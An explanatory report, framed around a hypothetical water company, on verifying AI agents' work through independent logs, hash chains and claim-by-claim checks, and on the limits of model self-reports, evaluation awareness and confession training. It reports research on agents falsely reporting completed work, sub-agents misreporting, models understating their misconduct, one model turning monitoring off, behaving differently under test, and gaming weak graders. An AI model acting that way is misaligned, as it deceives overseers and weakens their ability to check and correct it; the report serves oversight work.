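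This gap is partly due to differences in how often each model asks late. One of the three, Muse, asked afterwards in 43% of its violations and gave false reports about 70% of the time whether it had asked or not. In the other two models, late requests were rare, but false reports were 11 to 23 times as common after them. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found that a late request was associated with a 2.8-fold higher risk of a false report. Late requests are still a useful warning sign, and software can detect them by comparing two timestamps.

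The researchers also inserted the true activity log into the agent's text just before it wrote the report. Among agents that had asked permission afterwards, this lowered the rate of false reports only from 0.80 to 0.71. Hollin therefore can't fix false reports by reminding the agent what it did. Someone or something other than the agent has to compare the report with the log.

### What the log should contain

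For each action, Hollin's log should hold the time, the agent and its version, the function it called, the exact inputs, the result (including any error) and a reference to any approval. The inputs are easy to neglect, but without them an entry such as "email sent" doesn't show whether the message went to the right customer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, criticises a draft internet standard because its minimum fields for an audit record include the action requested but not details such as the recipient.

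Approvals need particular care because the agent's own interface often records them. Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's log records a click on "confirm" in the chat window. But company policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand on a separate authorisation server, which has no record of that approval. The click shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under somebody's account. If Hollin requires approval for refunds above €100, its approval system should record the account and the amount before the agent can pay.

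*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds messages between agents, intermediate files and snapshots of the system's state to the list of useful evidence. Hollin probably doesn't need all of these for changes to payment dates. It would need the intermediate files if it asked the agent to calculate 200,000 bills, because the agent could make the final call correctly but use figures from a spreadsheet that contains errors.

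A harness can also miss actions that its designers meant it to record. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that records coding sessions through hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at set moments, such as before and after a tool call. Hooks may not catch every kind of tool call, so the recording tool also keeps the full transcript and flags any lines it can't interpret. Hollin can test its log by having the agent use each of its tools once, including one call that is bound to fail, and checking that every call produced an entry.

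Agents increasingly delegate parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents, and harnesses store the sub-agents' activity in different ways. Smyth and colleagues had to gather those records separately before they could measure coverage. In a further experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, they either required or prohibited delegation. Delegating led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

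A main agent usually sees a sub-agent's summary but not the results of its tool calls, so it can pass on a false claim without having seen anything that contradicts it. Suppose Hollin's agent gives three sub-agents 100 accounts each, and one of them stops after 88 but replies that it has finished. For that sub-agent, the main agent's log contains only the assignment and the reply. Only the sub-agent's own entries show that 12 accounts are missing. Each entry should therefore identify the agent that acted and the agent that assigned the work, and Hollin should check the main report against the sub-agents' actions, not their summaries.

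Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events. It applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product law. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

### Who writes the log

The harness's log is much better evidence than the final report, but the harness can also be faulty. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, even though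 they looked complete.

Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A user can't tell from a record alone whether it is misleading. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect an altered record. In one study, researchers altered one passage in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with the altered and original versions. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

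A second record, written by something other than the harness, worked much better. The researchers logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with every process the harness started and every file it changed. They then compared this record with the harness's own log, counting anything found only in the outside record as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as an invention or alteration. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The outside record took up at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers kept. Their tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so the method still needs testing on longer work.

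A second record that covers actions as well as messages can reveal falsehoods that a record of messages alone would miss. In one experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the message log, so the log contained the same falsehood. The record of processes still held the failed test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

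Hollin may already have a second record, because its customer database and email gateway keep logs that the agent's harness doesn't write. If the harness's log shows 2,000 changes in a week and the database shows 2,003 under the agent's account, the agent may have changed three records by a route the harness doesn't log, the harness may have lost three entries, or an employee may have used the agent's account. Hollin can rule out the last explanation by giving the agent an account that nobody else can use. It should compare individual changes as well as totals, since one missing entry and one invented entry would leave the total unchanged.

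### What a hash chain can and cannot detect

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. It uses hashes like those in a picture's Content Credentials, but the software computes the hash of each entry from both the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. A program checks the log by starting at h_0 and recomputing each hash in order. The design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a program, which returns the position of the first mismatch.

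A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the account number and the amount in euros, and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 100, three refunds produce this chain:

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund €40 to account 4471 | 7 × 100 + 4471 + 40 = 5211 | 211 |
| 2 | Refund €25 to account 5208 | 7 × 211 + 5208 + 25 = 6710 | 710 |
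| 3 | Refund €60 to account 6130 | 7 × 710 + 6130 + 60 = 11160 | 160 |

Suppose an intruder later changes the second refund from €25 to €5. Recomputing its hash now gives 7 × 211 + 5208 + 5 = 6690, whose last three digits, 690, don't match the stored 710. If the intruder replaces 710 with 690, the third entry no longer matches, because 7 × 690 + 6130 + 60 = 11020 gives 020 where the log has 160. The intruder can replace 160 with 020 as well, and the chain will then be consistent. Hollin will notice only if it has saved the original final hash, 160, somewhere the intruder can't reach. It also needs that saved hash to detect someone deleting the third entry, since the first two still form a valid chain.

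Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output is far longer than three digits. Its designers intended to make it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same hash.

If the agent refunded €250 but a faulty harness originally recorded €25, the hashes are again 211, 710 and 160, so every check succeeds. If the harness never recorded the second refund, the chain contains two entries, with the hashes 211 and 667, and is also valid. A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it, but not that the entries were true or complete.

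Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a working harness. They added a hash chain to its log, then made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with the outside record revealed the falsehood every time. A vendor that offers Hollin "tamper-proof logs" therefore addresses only part of the problem. Hollin should also ask which other system records the same actions.

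### Where to keep the log

The agent shouldn't be able to write to its own log, so the log shouldn't be in a folder the agent uses for its work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts examined after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

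*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which a separate machine decides whether to allow each tool call and records the decision and a sequence number in a hash chain. The operator can regularly copy the latest hash to storage that doesn't allow overwriting. With hourly copies, an intruder who gains control of the log can rewrite at most an hour's entries without creating a mismatch with a saved hash.

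This protects the log from the agent and from most intruders, but not from Hollin itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that if the operator controls the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. If Hollin expects a dispute with customers or its regulator, it should send the hourly hash to someone else, such as its auditor or a public timestamping service. Hollin doesn't have to share the log itself, and the hash reveals nothing useful about the customers. The model's provider may also hold copies of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own record exactly.

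Hollin may have to delete personal data from a log of customer accounts, but deleting an entry would break the chain. The *aiAuthZ* design avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and storing it separately, while the chain covers only a hash of the content and the decision. Hollin can then erase what a customer wrote and still show that the agent changed a record at 14:05 on Tuesday. For short content, such as a date of birth, Hollin should add a random value before computing the hash and erase that value along with the content. Otherwise, someone could recover the date by hashing every possible date.

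### Tying each claim to a log entry

With a reliable log, Hollin can check a final report claim by claim. What counts as evidence depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim in the report | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An action: "I moved the payment date on account 4471 to the 15th" | A call with that account and date, and a reply that it succeeded |
| An outcome: "All 300 bills are now correct" | A check of the bills, run after the last change, and its result |
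| Coverage: "I reviewed all 300 complaints" | An entry for each complaint on the original list |
| Something not done: "I contacted no customers" | No outgoing messages in the log or at the email gateway |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that when an agent reports an outcome, the interface should show the action that verified it, or mark the claim as unverified if there isn't one. For example, if an agent reports that it has corrected a set of bills, a record of the changes doesn't show that the bills are now correct, so the reader also needs to see the action that checked them.

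The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The system prompt tells the agent to give the number of a log entry after each claim.
2. The harness checks that the entry exists, that the call succeeded, and that names and amounts match.
3. A person examines the remaining claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or undecided.
4. Software lists the log entries that the report should have covered but didn't, including failed calls, irreversible actions, changes outside the request and permission requests made after the action.
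5. Software matches the log against the database and the email gateway.

The three verdicts in step 3 come from Zhao and require different amounts of evidence. A single unread complaint contradicts "I reviewed all 300", even if much of the log is missing. Supporting the claim requires a complete record. If Hollin lost an hour of the log in a system failure, claims about that hour are undecided, and the gap doesn't prove that the agent lied. Zhao did not test the method, so it is unknown how often auditors using it would reach the right verdict.

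The fourth step is meant to catch omissions. In the trials with the untrusted file, 49 of the 62 reports made no claim about the security problem, so there was nothing to check. Rules can catch failed calls and known irreversible commands, but they will miss a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for, which is one reason to have a person also read a few complete logs.

Figures from the coding sessions give an estimate of how long checking would take. Suppose Hollin's engineers run 100 agent sessions a week, each with 59 actions and a report of four claims. Reading all 5,900 actions at ten seconds each would take more than 16 hours. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich settled about 45% of claims with simple rules, such as matching a file's name. If Hollin could do the same, a person would have to check the other 220 of its 400 claims, which would take 7 hours and 20 minutes at two minutes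 each. Checking about 19 irreversible actions at a minute each would bring the total to roughly 7 hours and 40 minutes. The researchers gave most of the remaining claims to an AI model, but it agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample, so Hollin shouldn't yet use a model for those checks. If a full day is too much, staff can start with the outcome claims, which are about a third of all claims and would take just over four hours.

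The layout of the evidence affects how much a reader can check in those two minutes. The tool that Kim and colleagues built maps each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it, so a reader can work backwards from a conclusion. An AI model makes these links and can get them wrong, so the reader should open the log entry itself before accepting a claim. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a tool that groups a long log by task and shows each action beside the original evidence.

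People can check an agent's work faster without checking it more accurately. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed display of an agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Hollin should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers catch, rather than rely on their confidence to judge whether the procedure works.

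Hollin can save the most time by having software, rather than the model, produce the parts of the report that only require counting. Suppose 40 of the week's 2,000 changes went wrong, 30 because the database refused them and 10 because the agent changed the wrong account. The harness can report that the database accepted 1,970 changes and refused 30, and it can list the 30. The other 10 look like successes in the log. To find them, Hollin has to compare the account in each call with the account of the customer who made the request, so the harness must record both.

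## Asking a model about its own conduct and aims

The test team can't tell from the action log why Hollin's agent closed 300 complaints, or whether it would do the same under a different prompt, so they have to ask the model. They can interview it, as they might interview an employee after an incident. They can give it a questionnaire with fixed answers, such as a rating of its own honesty from 1 to 5. Or they can give it a tool that sends a report to a person or a monitoring program, which it is meant to call whenever it notices it has broken a rule.

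### Three reasons a self-report can be wrong

Suppose an AI agent closes 10% of complaints without replying, but answers in an interview that it never does. It may have no information about those closures, either in its context or from training. It may have the information, but the question may not elicit it. Or it may withhold the information. A language model can do this without planning to, if the information affects its other outputs but training or instructions have made an admission unlikely.

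| Reason | What points to it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | No wording recovers the fact, and other models answer the question about it just as well | Measure the behaviour instead |
| The question doesn't bring the knowledge out | A neutral rewording produces correct answers, while answers to unrelated control questions stay the same | Reword, then test the wording on cases with known answers |
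| The model withholds | The fact appears in its actions or its reasoning text, or it reports the fact when admitting it costs less | Look for other evidence, or change the training |

One way to rule out ignorance is to give the model the missing fact. In the experiment by Fayyazi and colleagues, most agents that had asked permission too late still gave false reports when shown the true log, so they didn't lack the facts. Hollin could also show the model a transcript of its own session, labelled as another agent's, and ask whether that agent broke a rule. If the model finds the breach there but denies it when the transcript is labelled as its own, it is withholding. If it misses the breach both times, it probably doesn't recognise it.

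### How well models predict their own conduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well AI models predict their own behavior. They used nine evaluations, mostly of misconduct such as lying under pressure or gaming a score, to measure how often nine models misbehaved in different conditions. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates, with questions that began "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you ..."

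Suppose Hollin's agent closes 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of five kinds of complaint without replying, and the model predicts 0% for all five. Its predictions are 15.4 percentage points too low on average, and they don't help staff decide which kind of complaint to inspect. The researchers measured the second problem with a correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise in exact proportion to the measured rates and 0 when the two are unrelated. They scored constant predictions like these as 0.

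| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured conduct |
|---|---|
| How often would you do this? | +0.04 |
| How often would capable AI agents do this? | +0.16 |
| In which of these two situations are you more likely to do it? | +0.22 |
| How often would you do this, given the exact test items? | +0.24 |
| How often would capable AI agents do this, given the exact test items? | +0.28 |
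| The other models' measured conduct, with no question asked | +0.53 |

Paired comparisons did better than direct questions, but their correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The answers were also barely specific to the model that gave them. When a model could see the exact items, its predictions correlated with its own conduct at 0.27 and with other models' conduct at 0.25. When the researchers supplied a record of the model's past behaviour, an outside model made better use of it than the model itself did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general.

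Naming the model itself in the question made its answer more flattering. Direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low in a test of misuse under pressure. For harmful conduct, models gave figures 15 points lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general.

The researchers used a survey method called a list experiment to test whether models were hiding what they knew. Hollin could ask the model in some conversations how many of four harmless habits it has, and in others add "closing complaints without replying" as a fifth. If the average count rises from 1.8 to 2.1, the model has in effect admitted to the fifth habit 30% of the time without naming it. On six smaller models and four evaluations, this method produced a correlation of 0.00. This suggests that the models didn't know, since a model that knew should have disclosed more when it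 could deny having done so.

Another result looks more like withholding. When the question spelled out that the conduct meant choosing a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%, so the added information made its answers less candid. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from a flattering bias, and both may be present. Ignorance would explain why models can't tell which situations are risky for them, and the bias would explain why the overall figure is too low.

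In the study's evaluations with long agent tasks, models saw only the start of each task, and several of the strongest models misbehaved too rarely to test predictions of their misbehavior. Larger models showed no clear advantage, but the estimate was imprecise, and developers have since released stronger models.

### What models can report about themselves

Models do better at describing a large change that training has made in them. In earlier research, models fine-tuned to write insecure code or make risky decisions could describe these habits without seeing examples of them. For *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful on other subjects too. They then retrained the models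 on correct material. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of their output.

The self-ratings improved more than the conduct did, though. After retraining, the trivia models' average harm score fell 39%, from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-rating fell 77%, from 0.62 to 0.14. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. Someone who relied on the questionnaire would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

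These results are compatible with the near-zero correlation in *Strangers to Themselves*, because Vaugrante and colleagues compared very different versions of a model, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked each model in which situations it behaved worse. Hollin could therefore give every new version the same questionnaire and investigate when the ratings get worse, but unchanged ratings shouldn't reassure it. Self-knowledge in one area also may not extend to another. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the internal representations behind it are domain-specific, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes the ability as unreliable unless developers train for it.

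A separate line of research asks whether models can report their current internal states. A model can accurately call itself a language model just by repeating what it learned in training, so a correct answer isn't enough to show this ability. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires, among other things, that the report would change if the internal state did. Researchers test this by changing the state directly.

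As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capitals, then added it to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stressed that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The most capable models tested did best, though, and newer ones may have improved.

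The wording of a question can greatly affect a model's answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model and then asked about them. With a plain question, the chance of a "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a model might detect an injection, these rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Readings from inside the model showed a strong signal for "yes" that faded just before the output, so the plain question had evidently failed to bring out information the model had. But the same explanation reduced a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which shows that wording that works on one model can mislead on another.

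Some of these successes may have simpler explanations. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injections could push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for this with control questions. The injections barely changed answers to simple factual questions but shifted answers to confusing ones by up to 25.8 percentage points, so they did have some general effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four models often reported these as injections too, which suggests that they had noticed something unusual without identifying a change to their internal state. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models that detect an injection often make up what it was.

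Inspecting a model's activations doesn't establish what it knows either, because finding information in them doesn't show that the model can use it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify that sentence from the activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. But the probe also scored 37%, against 11% for guessing, on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model knew which sentence was altered and failed to report it.

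A model may not report an internal state however it is asked. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name the state without error. Yet no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence for privileged self-access mixed. The experiments also concern artificial states that researchers planted and could check. There is no such check for an answer to Hollin's question about why the agent closed complaints.

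### Whether models flag their own misconduct

A model that recognises its misconduct may still not report it. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools that they could use while working to alert an AI or human monitor. Each report had to name the misconduct, rate its severity and quote the evidence. The researchers used 50 cases for each of three kinds of misconduct: sycophancy (letting a hint sway the answer), reward hacking (following a hint that looked like a leaked answer) and bias (such as tailoring financial advice to the user's age). Another model, GPT-5, read every session and decided which warranted a report.

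When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of warranted cases on average. The figure rose to 87% when the prompt required them to use at least one tool, and to 147% when it tied their final evaluation to using one. At 147%, there are more reports than warranted cases, so at least 47 of every 147 reports are duplicates or false alarms, and staff have to read them all to find out which. The 87% also overstates how well the requirement worked, because it averages very different models. With reporting required, gpt-oss-120b filed reports in about 72% of cases when only 57% warranted one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached about 22%.

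Golchin and Wetter write that the models never reported high-severity misconduct, meaning that no model rated its own conduct "high". The models did report some serious cases, but rated them as minor. Of 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high, the models rated 474 low. They were better at naming the kind of misconduct, although their accuracy varied. If Hollin adopts such a tool, it should ignore the severity field, because sorting by it would put serious breaches among the trivial ones.

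Given a choice between an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer, and almost never the lead. The researchers interpret this as a preference for leniency. The low severity ratings could also explain it, since a minor matter would normally go to a junior reviewer. In another test, the models' first calls failed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned monitoring off in 47% of its runs with two monitors. Hollin should route reports itself and leave out the option to turn monitoring off.

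Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting rate to unwillingness, on the grounds that these models are good at using tools. But skill with tools shows only that a model can send a report, not that it has noticed its misconduct. The severity ratings are better evidence that models are biased in their own favor, because a model gave them after it had identified the case. The samples are also small, and the results all depend on one AI judge, GPT-5. If GPT-5 flagged harmless sessions, the true reporting rate was higher than 16%, and if it rated severity too high, the models understated their misconduct less than it appears. The study gives Hollin good reason to expect little from voluntary reports, but its estimate of the reporting rate is not reliable enough to use in planning.

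### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Even a model that reports its conduct accurately and honestly can mislead Hollin if it behaves differently in tests. Suppose the model closes 1% of complaints without replying when a session looks like a test, and 10% when it looks real. If asked during testing how often it does this in sessions like the current one, it could truthfully answer 1%. If it treats 80% of live sessions as real and the rest as tests, then after launch it will close 8.2% of complaints without replying.

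Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models classify transcripts as one or the other. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. Some kinds of misconduct increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts. Anthropic's evaluations may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it is in use. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation. Suspecting a test may be one way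 the model recognises attempts at misuse, and it might do the same with real users.

Testers can't solve the problem by discarding the sessions in which a model mentions being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without a reasoning step mention being tested less than 1% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models examined distinguished test prompts from real ones internally, regardless of what they wrote. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model has significant awareness of evaluation and doesn't always put it into words.

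An interview is a strong clue that the model is being tested, since customers rarely ask a water company's agent how it would behave if nobody were watching. Hollin can reduce such clues by building its tests from real sessions, with personal details removed. It can also ask the same questions with and without signs of a test. If the answers differ, they depend on the setting and are a poor guide to live use. If they match, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests, so Hollin needs to keep measuring its conduct after launch.

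### "Did you write this?"

A teacher who suspects a student used AI may paste the essay into a chatbot and ask whether the chatbot wrote it. The model usually can't look this up, because it has no memory of other people's conversations. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes the task as judging authorship from patterns in the text rather than from memory of writing it.

Models are unreliable at identifying their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written particular texts. Most scored below 90%, the score they would have got by always answering "no", since each model had written only one in ten of the texts. They rarely claimed a text as their own, and when they had to name which of the ten models wrote it, they did little better than chance. Earlier studies, which *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) summarises, had found that several models could recognise their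 own summaries or continuations, so the result seems to depend on the task and the prompt.

A model may have some information about whether it wrote a text that its answer doesn't reflect. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models are more certain about what comes next when they read their own text than when they read another model's. A claim of authorship can also be false for reasons the model can't detect. When Lindsey inserted an odd word into Claude's reply, Claude normally called it an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

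A model's "yes" or "no" should not count against a student. A watermark detector or the chatbot account's history is better evidence, though neither covers every tool. If a customer asks Marta whether she wrote a particular letter, Hollin should have the harness search its records of sent messages, and Marta should say she can't tell from the text alone.

### Wording, repetition and weight

Hollin should describe conduct neutrally, asking about "closing a complaint without sending a reply" and not about "neglecting customers", because the more incriminating wording may produce a denial. It should preferably ask the model to compare two situations, and swap their order half the time in case the model tends to pick whichever comes first. It can also ask how often capable AI agents in general would do the same. That answer is less flattering than the model's answer about itself, but no more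 specific to Hollin's agent. If Hollin has measurements from a similar model, they are likely to be a better guide than either answer.

Staff should include some questions whose answers they already know. For example, they can ask whether the agent emailed a certain customer last Tuesday, which they can check in the log, or whether it switched off a pump, when it has no access to the pumps. If the model denies an email that the log shows it sent, or says it switched off a pump, staff have less reason to trust its other answers.

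Asking a model the same question twenty times adds little. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, even though they were barely accurate. Staff would learn more by wording the question five ways and asking each version in four new conversations, because they could see whether the answer depends on the wording. The conversations need to be separate because a model that can read its earlier denial is likely to repeat it.

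How much an answer should count depends on how often faulty and sound agents would each give it. Suppose Hollin thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a certain fault:

| Faulty agents that admit it | Sound agents that admit it anyway | Chance of the fault after a denial | Chance of the fault after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 16% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 2% | 2% | 92% |

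The first row uses the 16% rate of optional reporting from Golchin and Wetter's study. At that rate, a denial barely changes the estimate, because most faulty agents would also deny the fault, while an admission more than triples it. In the second row, an admission provides no evidence of a fault, because sound agents admit to one just as often as faulty agents do. Rewards for reporting can push a model toward such false admissions. A denial is reassuring only if faulty agents nearly always admit the fault, as in the third row, and Hollin would need evidence that its model would do so.

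Hollin should decide before the interview how it will act on each answer. If the model admits to something, Hollin should delay the launch while staff search the log for the conduct described, because the admission may be false. Hollin should still run every test it had planned after a denial.

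## Training a model to disclose honestly

A faulty model's training largely determines whether it admits its fault when Hollin asks. Since late 2025, researchers have published several training methods meant to make such admissions more likely. Hollin can't apply most of them to a model it only rents, but it can ask which ones the developer used and how the developer tested the result.

### How ordinary training can teach concealment

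Much fine-tuning is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on simulated billing complaints, with a grader that reads only the agent's last message to the customer. In some attempts, the database rejects the agent's correction to a bill. If the agent then writes that it has corrected the bill, the grader gives it 8 out of 10, and if it admits that it couldn't, the grader gives it 3. Over thousands of attempts, the agent learns to send the false message more often because the grader rewards messages that look like success, even though the developer never asked the agent to conceal anything.

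Training can discourage honest disclosure even when the grader can't be fooled. If a program checks the database and gives every failed attempt zero, a false claim of success gets no reward. But training then makes everything in the failed attempt less likely, including any admission of failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that this side effect worked against admissions in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, exempting the admission from the penalty raised the disclosure rate by an average of 19 percentage points.

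The main experiment used a small model and a puzzle in which it had to reach a target number by combining four others. The model first learned to admit failed attempts, then went through the same reinforcement learning in 20 separate runs, which rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted depended largely on chance, ranging from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, compared with 68% before the reinforcement learning, and half of the models admitted a larger share than the model they started from.

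Tiny differences in training were enough to change how often a model admitted failures. In one test, the researchers saved a model halfway through training and resumed from that point ten times, changing only the later random draws. The final disclosure rates ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread in eight such tests. A developer that retrains a model and gets the same task score therefore can't assume that the new version admits failures as often as the old one.

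Feng and colleagues made disclosure more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This made the smallest models solve fewer puzzles, while larger ones solved slightly more. The penalty can only preserve a habit of disclosure the model already has. In another experiment, the models' use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied from 0% to 90% across runs when no rule governed it. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Training may likewise create a dependable habit of disclosure if it specifies when the model should disclose.

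AI systems also sometimes conceal things knowingly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated when a test conflicted with the specification for their code. In 97% of the episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

### Confessions and their separate reward

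OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes rewarding admissions separately from the work they concern. The model produces two outputs, its ordinary answer and a confession about where that answer fell short. Training has four steps:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message requests a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
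3. A separate judge, itself an AI model, scores the confession only for honesty.
4. The training software applies the first score to the answer and the second to the confession.

Suppose the billing agent falsely tells a customer that her bill is now correct, and that answer scores 8 out of 10. If the agent then confesses that the database rejected the change, the confession can earn full marks while the answer keeps its 8. If a single score covered both, the confession would probably have lowered it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

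OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A full pardon has the same effect in Kaplow and Shavell's model. A developer can still use confessions to find and repair the grader that rewarded the false message, but lowering the answer's score whenever the model confesses restores the incentive to hide bad behaviour.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks unlike those in its training, designed to provoke it to cheat, break instructions, invent facts and scheme. On average, the model had a 4.4% probability of breaking an instruction and then failing to confess. Judging by the wording, this seems to be a share of all cases, not of violations. That would mean the model failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth. A developer quoting such a figure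 to Hollin should also say how often the model misbehaved.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both outputs. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge more and more often. Yet its confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures. Admitting that a sentence has the wrong length is easier for a model than writing one of exactly 12 words, and even a weak judge can check a specific admission. The result is encouraging for faults that are obvious once someone points them out, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model would honestly disclose its reasons or aims, which a judge can't check by counting words.

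### How much confession training added

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before this training. To measure the improvement, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The confessions changed little when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say that it was unsure.

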